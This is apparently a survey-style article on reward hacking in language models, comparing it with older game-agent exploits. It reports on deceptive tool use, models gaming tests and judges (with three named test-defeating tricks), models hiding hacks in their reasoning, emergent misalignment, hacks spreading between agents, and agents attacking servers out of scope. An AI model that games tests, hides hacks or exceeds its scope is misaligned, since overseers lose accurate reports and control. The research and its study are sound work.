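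OpenAI reported a similar fault in the training of its chat model GPT-5.1. In a passage quoted by Jayjader, a Lemmy forum user, OpenAI explains that a bug in training "inadvertently rewarded superficial web-tool use". The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI called this "Calculator Hacking" and wrote that it made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release. OpenAI doesn't explain in the quoted passage how the bug worked, but the reward may have depended on whether the model used the tool and not on what it found.

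According to the website AI Productivity, OpenAI studied the behaviour by removing users' identities and the original replies from ChatGPT conversations, having unreleased models write new replies, and using automated monitors to look for deception. Ordinary requests can reveal a habit that a test written in advance would miss, because nobody has to guess which habit to look for.

### Judges that a model can mislead

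Many tasks have no simple test, so developers use a language model to judge the results. Zhang and colleagues did this for office tasks involving email, calendars and documents. To use a tool, such as one that fetches an email, the model being trained had to write its request in a fixed format. Requests in the wrong format failed, but the judge hardly penalised them. One attempt earned the full reward of 1 although the software had rejected 90 requests in 144 turns. Two training steps later, all 256 office attempts used for training contained rejected requests, and performance collapsed.

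Zhang and colleagues tried three repairs. They first subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each format error, then shortened the attempts, but performance collapsed again each time. Finally, they ended an attempt with zero reward at the first malformed request, and training stayed stable for the next 100 steps, the last they report. The judge had been rewarding attempts that contained malformed requests, which reinforced everything in those attempts, including the malformed requests, even though these had not themselves earned the reward.

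Dharna and colleagues report two cases in which a search misled a judge without changing any model's weights. In one, Pourcel and colleagues used one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that said a puzzle needed a skill such as tree traversal, when the code was simple and unrelated. The second repeated these claims in its labels, so the collection appeared far more varied than it was. Pourcel and colleagues solved the problem by showing the labelling model only the code.

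Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe replies. A second model scored each reply, and the search found strange prompts that caused this second model to mark safe replies as unsafe. A judge that compared replies instead of scoring each one was harder to exploit.

A rating model can also score one narrow kind of answer too highly. Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a language model to produce text that another model would rate as positive. The rating model apparently gave weddings especially high scores. However a story began, the language model steered it towards a wedding party, and at least once it abandoned the story to start an unrelated one about a wedding.

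### Correct solutions that fail

In all these cases, a model gained reward from the flaw. Tests can also reject correct code. A model can't gain reward from that kind of flaw, so it can stay hidden, as the dead motor in the OSCAR-6 robot arm did. People find these flaws by checking the tasks.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had already checked once. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, and The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, report the results. OpenAI looked at 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent, or 16.4 percent of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

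High scores on this benchmark are therefore hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues list a published score of 97.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, which means that it failed 15 tasks and passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. The flawed tests reject some correct solutions and accept others, so a model could pass by choosing the same details as the original programmers. It could also pass by remembering the original fix or finding a copy, and its score would be the same in each case.

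A test that rejects correct code can also encourage hacking. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave models programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. Models hacked much more often on nine problems that the researchers identified as ambiguous. Some of these had several valid answers, but the tests accepted only one, with no rule for predicting which. In others, the tests could contradict the instructions, for example by expecting a zero where the problem asked for positive integers. If training compares eight attempts at such a problem and only a hacked one passes, it reinforces only the hack.

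### What hacked runs do to a measurement

NIST, the American standards institute, warns that models which may have learned to hack rewards in training can also exploit loopholes in evaluation tasks. Gui cites an analysis by the coding-tool company Cursor, which found that one leading model had retrieved the existing fix in most of its successful attempts. The model's score fell substantially after Cursor sealed the Git history and blocked web access. Part of the drop may be because blocking the web also removed access to manuals that an honest programmer would consult.

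Evaluators who find a hacked run have to decide how to count it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and it solves 40 honestly, passes 20 by hacking and fails 40.

| Treatment of the hacked runs | Success rate | Time horizon |
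|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60 percent | More than eight hours |
| Leave them out | 50 percent | Eight hours |
| Count them as failures | 40 percent | Less than eight hours |

There is some justification for counting a hacked run as a failure, since the model did not complete the task, and some for not doing so, since the model might have solved it honestly without the loophole. METR said its June 2026 time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

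### Detecting hacks automatically

Training produces far more attempts than people can read, so developers would like other models to find the hacks. Deshpande and colleagues tested how well this works. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic records of coding sessions, each with about 26 messages between a user and a coding assistant. Three software engineers reviewed the records. The final set has 517 records. Of these, 249 are clean, and each of the others contains at least one of 54 kinds of hack.

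The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it saw one record at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several. These percentages are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of hacks found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Deshpande and colleagues average each detector's score over the two possible verdicts, hacked and clean. On this mix of records, random guessing would score about 50 percent. A detector that scores 45 percent can still be more useful than guessing if it seldom raises false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it was given one record at a time, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it was given ten records together.

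The detectors often mistakenly labeled a record clean when the user had accepted a hacked solution or the assistant had openly described what it was doing. They were much better at identifying changes to tests than hacks that depended on context, such as the use of leaked information.

This difference may explain why Gabor and colleagues had a more favourable result. They found a language model highly effective at detecting hacks in unambiguous problems, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Their environment encouraged models to write the expected answers into the code or edit the test files, which are among the easier hacks to recognise. The records in the other study were also deliberately subtle, and real hacks may be more obvious.

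A partly reliable detector would still leave many hacks in training. In the early CodeWorld run, 42.84 percent of the rewarded attempts used recovered code. If a detector had caught 60 percent of these with no false alarms, recovered code would still have accounted for about 23 percent of the attempts that kept their reward. The model would have kept learning from the hacks that the detector was worst at detecting.

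## What differs when the learner is a language model

The flaws that language models exploit in coding environments closely resemble the older ones. However, game agents like those that played Q*bert or CoastRunners usually start with random weights and come across exploits by chance, whereas a language model has been trained on text about software tests, code repositories and cheating before it attempts its first coding task.

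### What each learner starts with

| | Game or simulator agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before training on the task | Usually none | Text and code from much of the internet |
| How it first reaches an exploit | Random variation in its actions or weights | Often by trying something it can already describe |
| Information about what the designers want | Only the score | Written instructions as well as the score |
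| Range of tasks | Usually one game or simulator | Many kinds of task, with the same weights |
| How an exploit reaches another agent | Copied weights | Copied weights, or code and plans that the other agent reads |

Prior knowledge greatly shortens the search for exploits. An agent that moves at random may never find an exploit that needs many exact steps, but a language model can end a test program early with a single line of code that appeared many times in its pretraining data. If the model writes that line in one attempt out of 1,000, the exploit will soon turn up during training.

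Some of the older failures happened because the learner lacked knowledge. Dharna and colleagues describe a network that learned to control the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. Engineers would have avoided those coils because they knew the danger, but the network had no information about it. The researchers removed those coils from its control and retrained it. A language model might have been able to describe the danger if asked, so ignorance would be a weaker explanation if it had used the coils the same way.

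Language models can also recognise a test they have not been told about. In 2024 an Anthropic team hid a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents and asked Claude 3 Opus a question about it. The model found the sentence and added that somebody might have inserted it as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. The comment did no harm and gave the model no advantage. Ofria's digital organisms also responded to a test, but only after many generations of evolution.

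### The remedies OpenAI proposed in 2016

In its post about the boat race, OpenAI suggested that research on learning from demonstrations, human feedback, and transfer from similar tasks might prevent such failures. Developers now train language models with versions of all three.

Demonstrations would have helped in CoastRunners because most players try to finish the race, and an agent that imitated them would do the same. This works as long as the agent only imitates, because it has no score to exploit. Language models begin by imitating human text, but reinforcement learning then moves them towards whatever scores well. The network that played Minecraft went through the same two stages. Human recordings helped it with long tasks that random play would almost never complete, but it still learned to collect phantom items during reinforcement learning.

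Human text also contains descriptions of exploits. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues gave four small models synthetic documents that described three ways to defeat a common Python test program and called them misaligned, meaning contrary to what developers want. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, using instructions that did not mention hacking. All four models learned to hack. The documents had taught them both how the tricks worked and that developers disapproved, but the reward depended only on passing the tests.

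OpenAI also guessed that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how such feedback could work. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A second network learns a reward that predicts these choices. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the estimated chance that the person prefers the first is

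P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If one clip's predicted reward is 1 higher than another's, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 73 percent. The agent trains on the predicted reward while people keep comparing new clips.

People had to judge less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula. This makes OpenAI's guess about the boat plausible, since anyone watching could see it going in circles. Christiano and colleagues also found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept agents from exploiting errors in the predicted reward.

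Human feedback depends on what the judges can see. A robot hand trained on people's comparisons of video clips learned to hover between the camera and an object instead of grasping it. The predicted reward was an estimate of which clip a person would prefer, so a convincing imitation of a grasp received as much reward as a real one. More comparisons from the same camera angle would probably not have helped, because the judges would have kept making the same mistake until depth became easier to judge.

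Language models can mislead human judges in a similar way. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing without making answers more accurate. A model that stands in for human judges can also be wrong, like the one that overrated weddings.

The hope for transfer learning was that an agent trained on many similar games would infer a "common sense" reward for a new one, which in a racing game would probably be for finishing the race. OpenAI warned that an agent used to games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat it as equally minor in a new game where it mattered much more.

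In a close parallel, Klissarov and colleagues trained a NetHack agent with rewards based on a language model's judgment of progress. The agent still learned the hallucination trick, because better judgment of progress could not fix the code that identified the Oracle. Transfer worked better in a small copy of the boat race.

### The boat race on a grid

AI Safety Gridworlds (Leike et al., 2017) is a set of nine simple tasks on small grids. Some have two scores, a reward the agent observes and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the grids to text so that language models could play.

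In the boat race task, the agent earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress round the circuit. Stepping on and off the same arrow tile earns observed reward without progress. Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models that had no training on the task and did not tell them its goal. They ran each model for 100 episodes of at most 50 steps.

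| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 models (7 and 14 billion weights), after reinforcement learning on the task | about 22 | about 0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking inferred from the layout that it should go round the circuit, and it came close to the highest possible hidden score. OpenAI had hoped transfer would produce this result. GPT-5-mini made some progress, but in one recorded episode it spent the last steps moving back and forth between two squares, even after noting in its reasoning that it was doing so. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but it earned less than half as much observed reward as the model that completed laps.

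The trained models behaved more like the original boat. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen2.5 models scored near the bottom of the range. Afterwards, they stepped back and forth on one arrow and earned almost as much observed reward as the model that completed laps. A developer who looked only at observed reward would have missed the difference. The Qwen2.5 models never tried a full lap during training, so training could not reinforce one.

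Çağatan and Zhao tried four remedies across their tasks: giving credit to individual steps, telling the model to explore, letting it see more of its own past moves, and making its choices more random. None solved the problem. They think it arose because the models' initial competence led them straight to the nearest reward. But the small models had done badly before training, and the experiment included no network trained from scratch, so it cannot show that prior knowledge made the failure worse.

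A good hidden score can also be accidental. In another task, one tile may switch the agent off, and the designers don't want the agent to avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the highest hidden score of the four models, but its written reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

### An old problem or a new one?

One view is that language models exploit bugs for the same reason earlier agents did, but are better at finding them. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scores well, regardless of what the learner understands. A language model's knowledge makes it more likely to try an exploit, and its instructions may make it less likely to. If the exploit scores well and honest work doesn't, a few successes are still enough for training to make the exploit common. Dharna and colleagues take this view of the NetHack agent, whose behavior they call a familiar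 kind of reward hacking by a more competent agent. The looping Qwen2.5 models also fit this view. If it is right, the remedy is to repair the environment, as it was for Sims and Krcah.

The other view starts from the fact that nobody could have asked the boat to finish the race, whereas a language model gets its instructions in words and can often tell whether a piece of code follows them. A fuller description of a stacked brick would have helped with the robot arm, but a fuller description of the task may not help with a model that hacks anyway. The model can also hide the hack or argue that a rule doesn't apply, and training may reinforce those habits along with the hack. Since the same weights are used for many tasks, the habits could appear in others. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) points to the OpenAI agents that attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a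 company that hosts AI models, even though the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

If a language model is only a stronger searcher, instructions that forbid a hack should mainly delay it. But if the model's understanding of the rules changes what it learns, the wording of those instructions should also affect how it hacks and what else it does.

### Forbidding a hack

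Hu and colleagues tested this on the same four small models, without the synthetic documents. The instructions described the three tricks:

- ending the test program early with a status that means success;
- returning an object that claims to be equal to any answer;
- adding a configuration file that makes failed tests appear as passes.

Hu and colleagues then ended the instructions in one of five ways, taken from an earlier Anthropic study. These ranged from a request to hack, which would supposedly help developers find weak environments, to a warning that only dangerously misaligned systems would hack.

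Each model trained for 500 steps on 1,461 difficult programming problems. A correctly formatted answer earned 1 point, and passing the tests added 4 more. Hu and colleagues also checked each program with a stricter evaluator that the three tricks could not defeat, but its result did not affect the reward.

All four models learned to hack under all five wordings. Their pass rate on the ordinary tests rose, while their pass rate on the strict ones stayed near zero. Forbidding hacks delayed them and reduced them modestly. A calculation with invented rates shows why one would expect a delay. The models made 16 attempts at each problem. If 1 attempt in 100 is a hack, a group of 16 contains at least one about 15 percent of the time. If a prohibition cuts the rate to 1 in 1,000, that falls to 1.6 percent. The model takes longer to find the hack, but the first successful one still earns far more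 reward than the failed attempts in its group.

This result supports the stronger-searcher view, but the problems were so hard for these models that honest attempts almost never passed. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a prohibition would do on problems the models could solve honestly.

The wording had a much larger effect on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Another language model judged whether the reasoning before each hack openly described it. The table shows the percentage of hacks for which it did.

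| Instruction | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please hack | 98 | 99 | 91 | 99 |
| Hacking is acceptable | 99 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| No comment | 2 | 98 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not hack | 1 | 0 | 4 | 89 |
| Only misaligned systems hack | 1 | 2 | 59 | 90 |

When reward hacking was prohibited, both Qwen models almost always left the hack out of their reasoning or presented it as legitimate. Hu and colleagues tested whether the smaller model could still recognize hacks, and it correctly identified the tricks in multiple-choice questions. But when asked about using a trick itself, it often replied that the trick would prevent reward hacking. It sometimes gave this answer before reinforcement learning, and training made it more common.

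This is evidence of a real difference between the learners, since an agent steering a boat in a game cannot misdescribe its route, but it does not establish that the model intended to deceive. The reward depended on the tests and the format, and a model told not to hack may simply produce the kind of reasoning that usually follows such an instruction. Prohibiting hacks also does not always lead to concealment, since Gemma described its hacks openly.

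### Training a model's character

An instruction is a weak way to convey what developers want, because the model sees it only at the start of a task. Character training tries to make good conduct a lasting habit. Khursheed and colleagues applied it to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They wrote a constitution of five rules for the model to follow, including honesty, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Two other rules were preferences for America and for certain cheeses. The model did not have these preferences before, so they showed whether the training had worked.

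The researchers trained the model first on synthetic documents about the rules, then on example answers that followed them, and then with reinforcement learning in which another model graded its compliance. Afterwards it almost always chose the listed cheeses. They then trained it in coding environments where hacking earned reward, and evaluated it on coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program can pass only by hacking or by treating the tested cases specially.

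On one set of these tasks, reinforcement learning raised the hack rate of the original gpt-oss-20b from 3 to 38 percent. The character-trained models also learned to hack. Adding questions about the constitution to the training, and rewarding answers that followed it, did not reduce the hacking. Those questions were single-turn conversations, and what the models learned from them did not carry over to long coding sessions.

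Character training still had some effect after the models learned to hack code. Another test used short writing tasks with prompts that revealed a weakness in the scoring. For example, a model might be asked for a thank-you note and told that the score would count words like "grateful". The character-trained models exploited such weaknesses about half as often as gpt-oss-20b, which had also learned to hack code. Reward therefore overcame the character training on the kind of task where hacking had been rewarded, but did not erase its effect on other tasks.

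A second experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82 percent of these requests and the character-trained models to 60 percent, but after 120 steps the rates were about equal. Khursheed and colleagues found that training a model on a constitution without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so the delay did not come from learning that rule.

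The character-trained models preceded 92 percent of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". gpt-oss-20b did so for 34 percent of its harmful answers. The character-trained models took the rules into account in their reasoning but still produced the behaviour that earned reward. It made little difference whether the constitution based the rules on a value or stated them without explanation.

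The experiment used one moderately sized model, and every coding environment in the hacking experiment could be hacked. Ordinary training mixes flawed tasks with sound ones, so character training may be more likely to work there.

### Misbehaviour in other tasks

An agent trained on CoastRunners can only steer a boat, so its exploit stays in the game. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in production training had led to emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that develops from narrow training. This result bears directly on the second view, because the model must have learned something more general than how to pass a particular test.

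The effect does not always appear. Khursheed and colleagues found almost no egregious misbehaviour of this kind after teaching their models to hack. The models took harmful actions slightly more often in a test of agents, and one character-trained model lied more, but ordinary training in fixing bugs also increased lying. Yudelson and colleagues, who had built the hackable environments, also reported hacking without egregious misalignment. These results limit how far Anthropic's finding extends, but they do not refute it, because the models and training methods were different.

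If a model misbehaves more widely because training rewarded it for breaking a rule, permission to hack should reduce that wider misbehavior. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, permission made the hacking more open. But Khursheed and colleagues cite work by Jose and Stastny (2026) in which documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once a model had learned to hack. Permission in a task's instructions may work differently from documents a model read earlier in its training.

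### Hacks that spread from agent to agent

An evolutionary algorithm spreads an exploit by copying the candidate that found it. A language model can also pick up an exploit by reading another model's work. Hu and colleagues showed 14 other models some programs written by two of the models that had learned to hack after reading the synthetic documents. The programs solved different problems from the one each new model had to solve, and the researchers didn't change the new models' weights or tell them to hack.

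Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 52 to 85 percent of its submissions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69 to 77 percent, after seeing three to ten programs from the Qwen2.5-Coder-14B model that hacked. After the same exposure, GPT-5.5 and most of the smaller open-weight models hacked in less than 1 percent. A stronger searcher should be better at copying a trick, which may explain why the weak models rarely hacked. It does not explain GPT-5.5's low rate, because GPT-5.5 was capable of writing the hack.

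GPT-5.5 was less consistent when it could revise failed work. Of the tasks it failed on the first attempt, it went on to hack 15 percent after seeing three of the Qwen model's programs and 25 percent after seeing ten.

Hu and colleagues also passed programs along chains of agents and worked out when a hack would become more common. Suppose a small share x of the passing programs are hacks and each new agent sees k of them. The chance that it sees a hack is about kx. If it then copies the hack with probability θ, and otherwise passes with probability u, the share of hacks among its own passing programs is about kxθ/u. The hack therefore spreads if

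kθ/u > 1

With five programs and a 10 percent chance of copying, the value is 0.63 for an agent that passes 80 percent of its tasks and 1.25 for one that passes 40 percent. A hack spreads more easily on hard tasks because agents produce fewer legitimate programs to dilute it. In one set of chains on hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro also added comments that justified the hack, and these became more frequent and more persuasive from one agent to the next.

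Hacks also passed from one model to another through plans written in ordinary language. Llama-3.3-70B produced a hack on 41 percent of the problems when the hacking Qwen model wrote the plans and could revise them, and on none when the planner had not learned to hack. Asking the coding agent to review its own work reduced hacking but seldom eliminated it. Separate reviewing models blocked most hacked programs but also rejected some correct ones. Most of these reviewers let more hacks through when Hu and colleagues told them that the program had passed its tests.
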